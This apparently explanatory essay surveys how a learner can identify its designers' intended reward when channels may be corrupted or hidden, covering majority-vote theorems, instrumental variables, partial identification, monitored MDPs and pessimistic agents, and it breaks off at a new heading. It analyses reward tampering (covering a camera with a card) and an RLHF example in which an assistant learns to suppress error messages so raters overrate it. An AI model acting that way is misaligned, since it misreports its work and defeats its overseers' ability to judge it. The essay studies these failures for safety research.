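| Feedback | Observed while baking | Observed in the shower | Possible true rewards (cake, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's own reward | cake 0 | shower 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Both rewards from both states | cake 0, shower 1 | cake 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

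With cross-reports, any answer other than (0, 1) would require false reports from both states, and the robot knows that at most one can report falsely. This conclusion depends on the reports agreeing. If the robot observed a shower reward of 0 while baking and 1 in the shower, one state would have to be corrupt, but the robot could not tell which, so the shower's true reward could be either 0 or 1.

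### When a vote settles the true reward

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other, at most q states are corrupt, and some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have made sure they are not corrupt. Then some policy learns the entire true reward function R\* in a finite expected number of steps, provided that for every state s′ the agent can observe the reward of s′ from

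- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

The proof is short. A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. At most q reports are wrong, so if there are more than 2q reports, more than q are right. The correct reports all give the same value, because s′ has only one true reward. That value therefore gets more than q votes, and all other values together get at most q.

The agent still has to collect the reports, which it can do by acting at random. A random walk has some chance of following a good route to any given state, and each visit has some chance of yielding a report on any given s′, so the agent eventually receives every report. The paper's bound on the expected time is 4D × A^(2D) × n³ steps, where n is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the worst-case expected travel time under the best route. With ten states and ten actions, each leading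 straight to a different state, the bound is 400,000 steps, which is very loose, since a direct calculation gives about 520.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one observer per state, and one is more than 2q only if q is zero, so the theorem applies only if every state is safe or none is corrupt. With decoupled feedback that meets the theorem's conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has zero long-run regret per step. With only self-reports, the same kind of agent could have a regret of 0.9 per step when two of its ten states were corrupt. Five observers per state would be enough to prevent this.

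Suppose the robot can observe the shower's reward from five states, none of them known to be safe. A value remains possible if at most q reports contradict it.

| Five reports on the shower | Possible true rewards if q = 2 | Possible true rewards if q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

When q is 2, five observers are more than 2q, so the majority is always right. When q is 3, the robot would need seven observers to be sure in advance of getting an answer. Five may still be enough, as the first two rows show, but a three-to-two split doesn't settle the question because the three could be the corrupt ones.

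Everitt and colleagues note that slightly weaker conditions also work if the agent identifies corrupt states as it goes and excludes them. If q is 2, a three-to-two split shows that the two dissenting states are corrupt. No other state can then be corrupt, so the robot can trust every report from the remaining states, even one about something it can observe from only one place.

### Checking instruments against each other

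Econometricians check instruments in a similar way. Everitt and colleagues do not compare this method with decoupled feedback in their paper, and the econometricians cited here do not discuss rewards.

Suppose again that R = bM + u, and that several coins each decide whether a different card goes in front of the camera. Coin j changes the camera's reading by m_j and the reward by r_j. If it also affects the reward by some other route, such as an engineer's bonus, call that extra effect d_j. Then

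r_j / m_j = b + d_j / m_j.

A valid instrument has d_j = 0, so its ratio is b. With only one instrument, we can't check its ratio against another. With more instruments than unknown coefficients, the equation is overidentified, and the ratios of valid instruments should agree apart from sampling error. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) explains that Sargan developed a test of this agreement in 1958 and Hansen extended it to a wider family of estimators in 1982. If the test rejects, at least one instrument is probably invalid.

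Weak instruments make the test much less useful. In the earlier calculation, a card that changed M by 0.2 gave a standard error of 0.05 for b after 200 days with heads and 200 with tails. If that card's ratio is 1.0 and an equally strong card's is 0.8, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. The test statistic is roughly the square of that, 8, which is well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. But if the second card changed M by only 0.02, its standard error would be 0.5 and the statistic about 0.16, so the test would not detect the same disagreement. In simulations with two instruments, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) likewise found that the test had very little power when even one was weak.

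A rejection does not show which instrument is invalid. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) showed in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments* that an investigator may not need to know. In their example, four instruments change the cause by 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Changes in the outcome | Ratios | Conclusion if at most two instruments are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | b = 1 |
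| 1, 2, 6, 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | b = 1 or b = 2 |

Without the limit of two, the ratios in the top row would also allow b = 2, with only the fourth instrument valid. Kang and colleagues prove that b is always identified if fewer than half of the instruments are invalid. The limit here is looser, so identification depends on the observed ratios, just as it depended on the split among the five observers when q was 3.

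*Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, a later review by Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), gives the shortest proof. Suppose b and b′ both fit the data, each with more than half of the instruments valid. Two majorities of the same group must share a member, so at least one instrument is valid under both. Its ratio equals both b and b′, so b = b′. The argument also works for rewards, with uncorrupted states in place of valid instruments and reports in place of ratios.

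The review also describes the weaker plurality rule, which requires only that the valid instruments be the largest group with the same ratio. Four valid instruments out of ten are enough if no four of the other six share a wrong ratio. Invalid instruments therefore do less harm when their errors differ. An investigator can also refute the majority assumption if the errors are large enough to stand out from the noise and no group of more than half the instruments agrees.

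### What disagreement and agreement show

Disagreement is stronger evidence of error in Everitt and colleagues' setting than in econometrics. Each state has only one true reward, so if two reports on it differ, at least one is wrong. In econometrics, two valid instruments can give different estimates because, as Imbens points out, they may affect the treatment of different groups of people, who respond to it differently. Suppose one coin controls cards in rooms where the reward follows the camera, and another controls cards in rooms where it follows the box. Their ratios are 1 and 0, so the test would reject, even though both coins are valid and each ratio is correct for its own rooms.

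Agreement is weak evidence in both settings. The ratios agree whenever d_j / m_j is the same for every instrument, whether or not that value is zero. Suppose the reward follows the box, so b = 0, but the engineer adds a bonus equal to the change in the camera's reading whenever a card goes up. Every coin then gives a ratio of 1, however many coins are used. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) characterises the failures that the test cannot reliably detect even with unlimited data. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, conclude that such tests give little information about whether the assumptions of the underlying economic model hold.

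Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that without a limit on reward corruption, an agent cannot distinguish an environment where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. Decoupling does not rule out the reversed twin if every state reports 1 − R\*(s′) for every s′, because all five observers then give the same wrong reward for the shower. Setting q to 2 rules this out, but only because the designers have assumed that most states are accurate. This limit is a link assumption, and the agent cannot confirm from its reports that it holds.

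The reliability of a majority vote depends on whether the channels fail independently. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and each of five reports is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if a shared fault, such as a bug in software that all the sensors run, makes every report wrong 2% of the time, the majority's error rate cannot fall below 2%, however many such sensors the designers add. Adding a sensor of a different design would help more than adding another copy of an existing one.

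The two methods also address different questions. The ratios concern b, which is part of the answer to the cause question. The vote concerns R\*, and so addresses the intention question, but only because the theorem assumes that an uncorrupted report gives the reward the designers intended. Without that assumption, five instruments could agree perfectly because they all accurately measured the same thing, even if it was not what the designers wanted.

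### Reward as whatever most channels report

Designers could apply the idea to Cohen's box by pointing five cameras at it and rewarding the learner with the median reading, V. The hypothesis R = V then becomes another rival to the distal hypothesis. Suppose the box reads 0.40 and the learner covers one camera after another with cards reading 1.00, starting with camera 1.

| Cameras covered | Reward received | Predicted by R = W | Predicted by R = camera 1 | Predicted by R = V |
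|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the vote, a single card refutes the hypothesis that reward follows camera 1, which would have been correct if camera 1 were the only camera. The distal hypothesis survives one or two cards, but so does R = V, which correctly describes the new equipment. A third card therefore refutes the distal hypothesis.

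The designers have made the test harder to run and harder to hide. By the earlier reasoning about when a test is worthwhile, this might be enough to stop a learner that gave R = V a low prior probability or had little chance of controlling three cameras at once. But they have done less to complicate the rival hypothesis, because "the reading of most cameras" is about as short a description for five hundred cameras as for five.

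A learner could instead treat the readings as evidence about R\*, as Everitt and colleagues intend with their theorem, and trust the majority because it knows that few states are corrupt. But its access to the cards undermines that knowledge. In their formalism, the state includes which cameras are covered. Five cameras can be covered in 32 ways, and in 16 of these most of the cameras are covered. If the median is the learner's only feedback and it can reach all 32 arrangements, half of them are corrupt, and the theorem's condition fails because 32 is not more than twice 16. The proportion is the same for a single camera, which has two arrangements, one of them corrupt, so adding cameras makes tampering more laborious but does not reduce the share of states that are corrupt.

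A safe state is more useful than a larger vote. If the designers know that nobody can cover the cameras while the laboratory is locked, an evaluation given then is enough, no matter how many other arrangements are corrupt. They have to know this from the locks and equipment, because the readings would look the same if the designers were wrong.

The vote does not help the learner determine what its designers intended. The learner could still conclude that a high reading on most of the cameras was what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues found that no observation can refute conclusions of this kind.

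### Several routes to one object

Cohen took his terms from the problem of distal content, which arises for philosophers who try to explain what a mental state is about by what causes it. Such a theory has to select the right causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a blow to the head, which might produce the mental symbol for a dog even though the symbol does not mean a blow to the head.

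The problem of distal content remains even in ordinary cases. A worm casts an image on a toad's retina, and the image makes certain cells in the toad's brain fire. The worm and the image both cause the firing, so a theory that mentions only causes does not explain why the firing is about the worm rather than the image. This chain has the same form as W → M → R.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a solution in his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by sight or by smell, and both put the animal in the same internal state. Either cue can occur without the other, but the predator is present in both cases. The state is therefore about the predator, which is what the two routes have in common.

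Dretske did not discuss rewards, but the proposal resembles decoupled feedback when applied to them. Suppose the number on the box reaches the learner through the camera on some days and over a telephone line on others, with the unused device switched off. Each device's reading matches the reward only on the days that device is used, whereas the number on the box matches it every day.

Dretske himself considers the objection that a disjunction fits equally well. The animal's state could be about a certain image or a certain smell, and the reward could depend on the camera or the telephone, whichever is on. Like R = V, this is a proximal hypothesis that mentions several channels at once.

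Dretske replies that an animal that learns can acquire new routes to the same state. It might come to associate a particular birdcall with the predator, so no fixed list of stimuli would cover everything that produces the state over its lifetime. This reply is somewhat persuasive for rewards too. Suppose the designers install a radio link, and a learner that believes in the list "camera or telephone" spreads its prediction evenly over ten possible rewards. The reward that arrives then has a probability of 0.1 under the list hypothesis, compared with 1 under the distal hypothesis. Each new device would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the distal hypothesis by ten.

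But the learner could replace the list with a rule, "whatever the device in use is carrying". The rule makes the same predictions as the distal hypothesis for every new device, as long as the device works. Placing a card in front of the device in use would distinguish the two, and in Cohen's laboratory the rule would predict the reward correctly. Multiple routes therefore count against hypotheses that name particular channels, but not against one that defines the channel by its role.

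Other theories of content treat the chain differently. *Information and Content*, a survey, discusses Jerry Fodor's theory, which relies on asymmetric dependence. Put simply, if A causes a state only because B does, and not the other way round, the state is about B. On this simple version, the state in Cohen's laboratory is about the camera. Disconnecting the camera from the reward would also end the box's influence, but covering the box would leave the camera's influence intact.

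Karen Neander's theory is based on what a mechanism is for. On her account, the toad's visual system evolved to respond to the image because doing so made it respond to worms, not the other way around. Similarly, the engineer in the laboratory connected the reward to the camera because the camera shows the box, which would make the reward about W. But in the camera tester's laboratory, the engineer made the same connection for the sake of the camera's reading, and W, M and R have the same values there. To apply Neander's test, a learner would therefore need evidence about why the engineer connected the equipment that way.

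## What can be concluded when the goal is only partly identified

A learner that cannot fully identify what its designers want may still know enough to choose well. The robot that knew at most one of its two rooms was corrupt could not identify the true rewards for the shower and the cake, but the shower was at least as good in every case it could not rule out. Econometricians call this partial identification. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) dates the first such bounds to nearly a century ago and surveys the systematic programme that Charles Manski began in 1989.

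In Manski's programme, the investigator first uses the data alone to find which values of a quantity could have produced them, then adds assumptions and reports how far each one narrows the set. The aim is to show readers how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. The set may narrow to a single value, but Molinari writes that this is not the goal in itself. Weaker assumptions leave a wider set, but more people can believe the result. The approach suits a learner whose designers only partly understand its reward channel, though Molinari does not discuss rewards.

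### Bounds from partly unreliable reports

Suppose a learner must choose between two methods, A and B, for a task that either succeeds or fails. The designers have measured method B and know that it succeeds 75% of the time. For method A, the learner has only reports from its reward channel, which show success 90% of the time. In 1995 Joel Horowitz and Manski analysed data like these, in which some records are wrong and the investigator knows only an upper bound on how many.

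Suppose method A is used 100 times, with 90 reported successes and 10 reported failures, and at most 10% of the reports are wrong. At worst, ten of the reported successes were really failures, which leaves 80 successes. At best, all ten reported failures were really successes, which makes 100. The identified set for A's true success rate is therefore [0.8, 1], so A is better than B, whose rate is 0.75, even though A's exact rate is unknown. If up to 20% of the reports could be wrong, the set widens to [0.7, 1], and A might be worse than B.

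| Assumption about A's reports | A's true success rate | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | Unknown |
| At most 20% wrong | [0.7, 1] | Unknown |
| At most 10% wrong | [0.8, 1] | A |
| At most 20% wrong, with errors equally likely after successes and failures | [0.9, 1] | A |
| None wrong | 0.9 | A |

For the fourth row, let t be A's true success rate and e the chance that the channel misreports an outcome, which is the same for successes and failures. The reported success rate is then t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e. Setting this to 0.9 gives t = (0.9 − e)/(1 − 2e). Since t cannot exceed 1, e is at most 0.1, and t lies between 0.9 and 1. Knowing how the errors arise narrows the range for t more here than halving the limit on their number does.

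All the assumptions in the table are link assumptions, which cannot be tested using the reports. The assumption that errors are equally likely is plausible for a noisy wire but much less plausible for a channel the learner can influence, because a learner that covers the camera after each failure creates errors exactly where they raise its score.

### Choosing when the ranges overlap

When up to 20% of the reports could be wrong, the learner needs a rule for choosing between an option whose value is known only as a range and one whose value is known exactly. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is again the shortfall from the best option available.

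| | If A's true rate is 0.7 | If A's true rate is 1 | Worst success rate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Maximin picks B and minimax regret picks A. The rules disagree once more than 15% of A's reports could be wrong, because A's worst case then falls below 0.75. Minimax regret stays with A until 40% could be wrong. A learner that can randomise can lower its worst regret slightly, from 0.05 to about 0.042, by using A five times out of six.

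Both rules have drawbacks. Maximin considers only the worst case, so it would prefer B even if A's range were [0.7499, 1]. Minimax regret can change its choice between A and B when a third option is added, even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose method C always succeeds if A's true rate is 0.7 and never succeeds if it is 1. A's worst regret rises to 0.30, the gap between A and C when A's rate is 0.7. B's worst regret is still 0.25 and C's is 1, so the rule now picks B instead of A.

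A Bayesian learner would avoid both problems by averaging over the range. If it considered every rate from 0.7 to 1 equally likely, it would expect 0.85 from A and choose it. But within the identified set, that choice would depend entirely on its prior.

The choice of rule matters for tampering. Suppose the learner with the box and the camera wants to do what its designers want, but is unsure whether they value the number on the box or the number in the camera's view. The box reads 0.40, and the learner has time either to raise that number to 0.60 or to show the camera a card reading 1.00.

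| | Designers value the box | Designers value the camera's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the world | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hold up the card | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With maximin, the learner improves the world, because holding up the card guarantees only 0.40. With minimax regret, it holds up the card, because the worst regret from doing so is 0.20, compared with 0.40 for improving the world. If the learner had time for both, it would do both with either rule, obtaining 0.60 under the first hypothesis and 1.00 under the second. Neither hypothesis gives it a reason to leave the camera alone. A cautious rule protects only against the possibilities in the learner's set, so it could keep the learner from using the card only if that set included designers who object to cards.

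### Raters who see only part of what happened

Human feedback also leaves a set of possible goals when the people giving it cannot see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out how large this set is in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In the fully observed case, a rater sees every state in two sequences and picks the one they prefer. The return of a sequence, G, is the sum of its rewards. In the usual model of RLHF, if the first sequence's return is higher by d, the rater picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), up to a scale factor for how decisive the rater is. The difference in return can be calculated from this probability, so a rater who picks the first sequence 73% of the time values it about 1 more than the second. Enough comparisons therefore determine every difference in return, which determines G up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy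 is best.

Raters often see much less than this. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs the drivers for a graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the chip. The rater reads only a log. The assistant can attach an instruction to the installation command that throws away any error messages. With a small penalty for hiding a failure, the outcomes after a successful driver installation have these values for the rater:

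| What happened | CUDA entry in the log | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, normal logging | Success | 11 |
| CUDA installed, error messages suppressed | Success | 11 |
| CUDA failed, normal logging | Error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error messages suppressed | None | −5 |
| No attempt | None | 1 |

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. An attempt with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and one with suppressed errors is worth 3. But a rater who finds no CUDA entry can't tell whether an attempt failed or was never made. If the two seem equally likely, the rater values that log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for normal logging. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as accurate, so it teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

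Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores better than the best policy because it makes raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure, overjustification, means that a policy gives up real value to stop raters underestimating it. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. An attempt with normal logging is worth only −2.5, but it looks better to the rater than stopping, so the assistant learns to make the attempt. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that ordinary RLHF prefers to the truly best one must show at least one of these failures.

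### What the ratings leave open

Designers could try to correct for what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues assume that they know the rater's beliefs exactly and collect them in a belief matrix, **B**. Each row corresponds to a possible log, each column to a possible sequence of states, and each entry is the probability the rater gives that sequence after reading that log. Multiplying **B** by G gives the return the rater expects from each log, and the rater's choices depend on G only through these expected returns.

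Their theorem describes every return function that would lead to the same choices. Each one has the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

- G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log, so that **B**G′ = 0.
- G′ is itself a return function, meaning that it comes from adding up a reward for each state.

The paper calls the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. It equals ker **B** ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the ratings determine G up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind will remove the ambiguity, as with the learner that knew only that a + b = 1.

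In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log entry whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, the rater's feedback can't distinguish the true returns, 11 for each, from returns of 1 for normal logging and 21 for suppression, because both pairs average 11. Under the second pair, if half of all attempts succeed, an attempt with normal logging would be worth −1.5 and one with suppressed errors would be worth 8. A system that settled on these values would suppress errors, even though its designers had modelled the rater's view perfectly.

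Something similar would happen if the designer of the box and the camera rated only the camera's picture. Suppose the picture shows 1.00, and the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that this is the number on the box and a 10% chance that it is on a card in front of a box reading 0.40. A rating of 0.94 fits a designer who cares about the box, since 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94. It also fits a designer who would rate both situations 0.94.

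In a second example, the ambiguity vanishes. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no entry in the log, so it looks the same as no attempt. The rating of that log gives only an average of the two returns, but other logs make it possible to separate them. With invented numbers, and counting doing nothing as 0:

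- A failed NumPy attempt without Python is worth −1.
- Python followed by a failed NumPy attempt is worth 0.

A failed attempt therefore lowers the return by 1, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the rater thinks quiet success is 90% likely and values the ambiguous log at 5.5, quiet success must be worth 6, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Both values depend on the assumption that returns are sums of separate rewards, which implies that a failed attempt lowers the return equally with and without Python. If the rater minded a failure more once Python was in place, both values would be wrong. The assumption identifies a quantity by restricting the class of structures, as does the assumption that rainfall does not affect buyers.

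Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. They fitted a reward function to the raters' exact choice probabilities, then computed the best policy for it.

| Package and success rate | What the rater infers from a missing entry | Policy from ordinary RLHF | Policy when RLHF models the rater's view | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Attempt, suppress errors | Attempt, suppress errors | Attempt, normal logging |
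| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Attempt, normal logging | No attempt | No attempt |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | No attempt | Attempt, normal logging | Attempt, normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Attempt, detailed logging | Attempt, normal logging | Attempt, normal logging |

Modelling the rater's view gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF gave it in none. The theorem predicts the two NumPy successes. It also implies that ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and the paper attributes the one success there to luck. Ten training runs all ended with the same policy, so the luck was presumably in which of the compatible return functions the training method tends to find.

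Real designers would know the belief matrix only roughly. A further theorem guarantees that, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the paper also gives an example with ambiguity in which some compatible return functions lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

A larger difficulty is that people don't form beliefs about entire sequences of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, people watching a video of a simulated hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Designers who know the raters believed they saw a grasp can still learn from this feedback that the raters like grasping.

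In this model, the return is the sum of the features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature. Suppose the only features are grasping the ball and damaging the table. Raters give 5 to a video they believe shows a grasp without damage, and 2 to one they believe shows both. Damage therefore lowers the return by 3, so a run with damage and no grasp has a return of −3, even if nobody has rated one. Lang and Forré prove that there is no ambiguity whenever the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features raters believed they saw. Here, subtracting the first video's features from the second's gives the features of the run with damage alone. If raters never believed a video showed damage, how much they value damage would stay unidentified however many videos they rated.

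The raters' beliefs therefore have to vary, but they do not have to be accurate. However, someone has to know what those beliefs are, which is a demanding link assumption. Lang and Forré relax it by showing that designers can replace the true model with a broader one if the broader model can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but the paper is purely theoretical.

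### Rewards that the learner never sees

A reward channel can also stop transmitting. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody scolds the robot, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were home. In the paper's formalism, the environment produces a reward after every action, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent can influence the monitor, for instance by asking for supervision or moving to a room with sensors. The agent's task is to maximise all the rewards, including those it doesn't see.

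An agent must not treat a missing reward as zero. If it did, it would conclude that it could escape penalties by avoiding supervision or breaking the sensors. Parisi and colleagues prove that some algorithm learns an optimal policy if three conditions hold:

- The agent can get from any situation to any other.
- Every reward is visible in some circumstances.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows the true reward or nothing.

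The last condition is a strong link assumption. A truthful monitor may omit a reward but never reports a false one, so the agent knows exactly which rewards it is missing. In a corrupt reward process, a false reward looks the same to the agent as a true one.

When the agent can never see some of the rewards, several environments fit everything it could ever observe. They share the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, and differ only in the hidden rewards. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent never sees the result of going left. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) sets out a classification that fits variations on this example:

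- Solvable: one policy is optimal in every environment that fits. This would be the case if going left could lead only to a snake or an empty room, since going up would be best either way.
- Unsolvable: no policy is optimal in all of them. The original example is of this kind, because left is best if it leads to the treasure and up is best if it does not.
- Hopeless: every policy is optimal in at least one of them. This is an extreme form of the unsolvable case, and it arises if the agent never sees any rewards.

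Kazemipour and colleagues use "solvable" more narrowly, for cases where the agent can eventually see every reward. For other cases they adopt the maximin rule. Their minimax-optimal policy is the one that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their grid experiments gold is worth 0.1, treasure 1 and the snake −10, so the agent should go up. Minimax regret gives the same answer, because going up risks a regret of 0.9 and going left risks 10.1.

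An agent should not become pessimistic about a reward before it has tried to see it. Nor can it rely on optimism, the standard method of exploration, which assumes that unfamiliar actions yield high rewards until experience shows otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent expects the same high reward from either coin, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so it never revises its estimate and keeps taking the nearer coin. To learn what the coins are worth, it has to take an action that it knows will reduce its reward.

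The 2025 algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it rewards itself for seeing rewards it has not seen before. In the rest, it maximises its estimated reward, assigning the lowest possible value to anything still unseen. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that it comes close to the minimax-optimal policy after a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times larger when that chance is 5% than when it is 100%.

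The new algorithm did better than an earlier one from the 2024 exploration paper on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. Another test used a grid with a snake, gold, treasure and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier algorithm kept visiting the hidden cells because it never revised its random initial estimates for them, though the new algorithm's paper notes that pessimistic initial estimates would have fixed this in the long run.

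The hidden cells in that grid were all worth −10, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be true. If one of them had contained the treasure, the same policy would have missed it. An agent could instead estimate hidden rewards from similar ones it has seen. This can work well even in unsolvable cases, but it assumes that the hidden rewards resemble the visible ones, and an agent that generalises too freely will get them wrong.

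### An agent that expects the worst of anything new

The learner that had time to improve the world and hold up a card did both, because it had no hypothesis in which the card did harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent whose hypotheses automatically include such possibilities. The agent considers a very large class of world-models, each predicting its future observations and rewards. At every step it ranks the models by current probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among the selected models. The closer β is to 1, the more models it selects and the more pessimistic it is.

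Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions on its behalf. It hands over control when it believes the mentor might earn much more reward than its own pessimistic plan guarantees, or when that plan guarantees no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward one half, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

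The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent covering the camera. For each true world-model, there is a doomed version that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models are observationally equivalent until E happens, so no experience before then changes their relative odds. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the doomed model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

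Write w for the prior probability of the true world-model and c for the prior probability of the doomed version as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(cw).

If w is 1/100 and c is 1/1,000, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep this probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could bring the effective value of w much closer to 1. With w near 1, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

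This agent counts the reward it receives, so it has not identified what its designers want. It may even be sure that its reward comes from the camera. It still leaves the camera alone because it cannot rule out that covering the camera would end all reward. Nobody has to describe the forbidden event in advance, because the theorem covers every event simple enough, in a precise computational sense, for the agent's models to detect.

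For the same reason, the agent is as wary of good new actions as of bad ones. It would avoid curing a disease by a new method, just as it avoids covering the camera, unless the mentor had done so first. The mentor also has to be trustworthy. If the mentor once covered the camera, the theorem would no longer apply to covering the camera in general. It would still apply to narrower events, such as the agent covering the camera with its own arm, but the doomed model for a narrower event takes longer to describe. Under a prior that favours simplicity, c would therefore be smaller and β would have to be higher. Cohen and Hutter also offer no practical algorithm for powerful agents of this kind, and their guarantee about matching the mentor has no time bound.

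### Whether caution can replace identification

Caution alone does not help the robot that faces the reversed twins. Under either maximin or minimax regret, the robot can do no better than toss a coin between the shower and the cake, which guarantees an average true reward of 0.5 per step.

Suppose the robot could also stand in the hallway and knew that this had a true reward of 0.6. Both rules would then choose the hallway, and the robot would no longer need to know which twin it was in. But it would need to know the hallway's true reward, which it could not learn from its observed rewards. The designers might have provided this information by making the hallway a safe state or by telling the robot its value in some other way.

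The other cautious choices also rest on something known. Method B was cautious because the designers had measured it. Going up was cautious because a truthful monitor had shown the agent the gold. The pessimistic agent keeps to what its mentor has already done because its designers trust that mentor. In each case, acting cautiously requires identifying only one acceptable course of action instead of the whole goal. That is often much easier, especially if the learner can watch what its designers choose to do themselves.

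## Inferring the goal from the designer's own behaviour

A designer who pulls a card away from the camera reveals something about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses this kind of evidence. The learner receives no rewards. It watches someone act, assumes that the actions serve a goal, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. If that person is the designer, their actions are direct evidence about the intention question.

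Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. An early example is John Rust's 1987 study of decisions about when to replace bus engines. The two fields used different vocabularies for decades, but Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their standard models coincide.

### From choices to rewards

In the shared model, a person in state s takes an action a, gets an immediate reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the person cares about the next period relative to this one. Three equations describe the person's behaviour:

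- Value of an action: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]
- Value of a state: V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions
- Probability of choosing a in s: exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s))

Better actions are more likely, but every action is possible. With two actions, this is the rule RLHF usually assumes for raters comparing two sequences.

Economists attribute the randomness in a person's choices to private reasons, unseen by the observer, that add a random amount to the appeal of each action. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the person gets a bonus for varied behaviour. Kang shows that, with a standard distribution for the private reasons and a bonus of matching size, both explanations imply the same choice probabilities. The equivalence is harmless here because both explanations have the same reward function.

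As with raters, randomness in a person's choices helps the observer, because someone who never chose poorly would reveal which action was best but not how much better it was than the others.

### The shaping term

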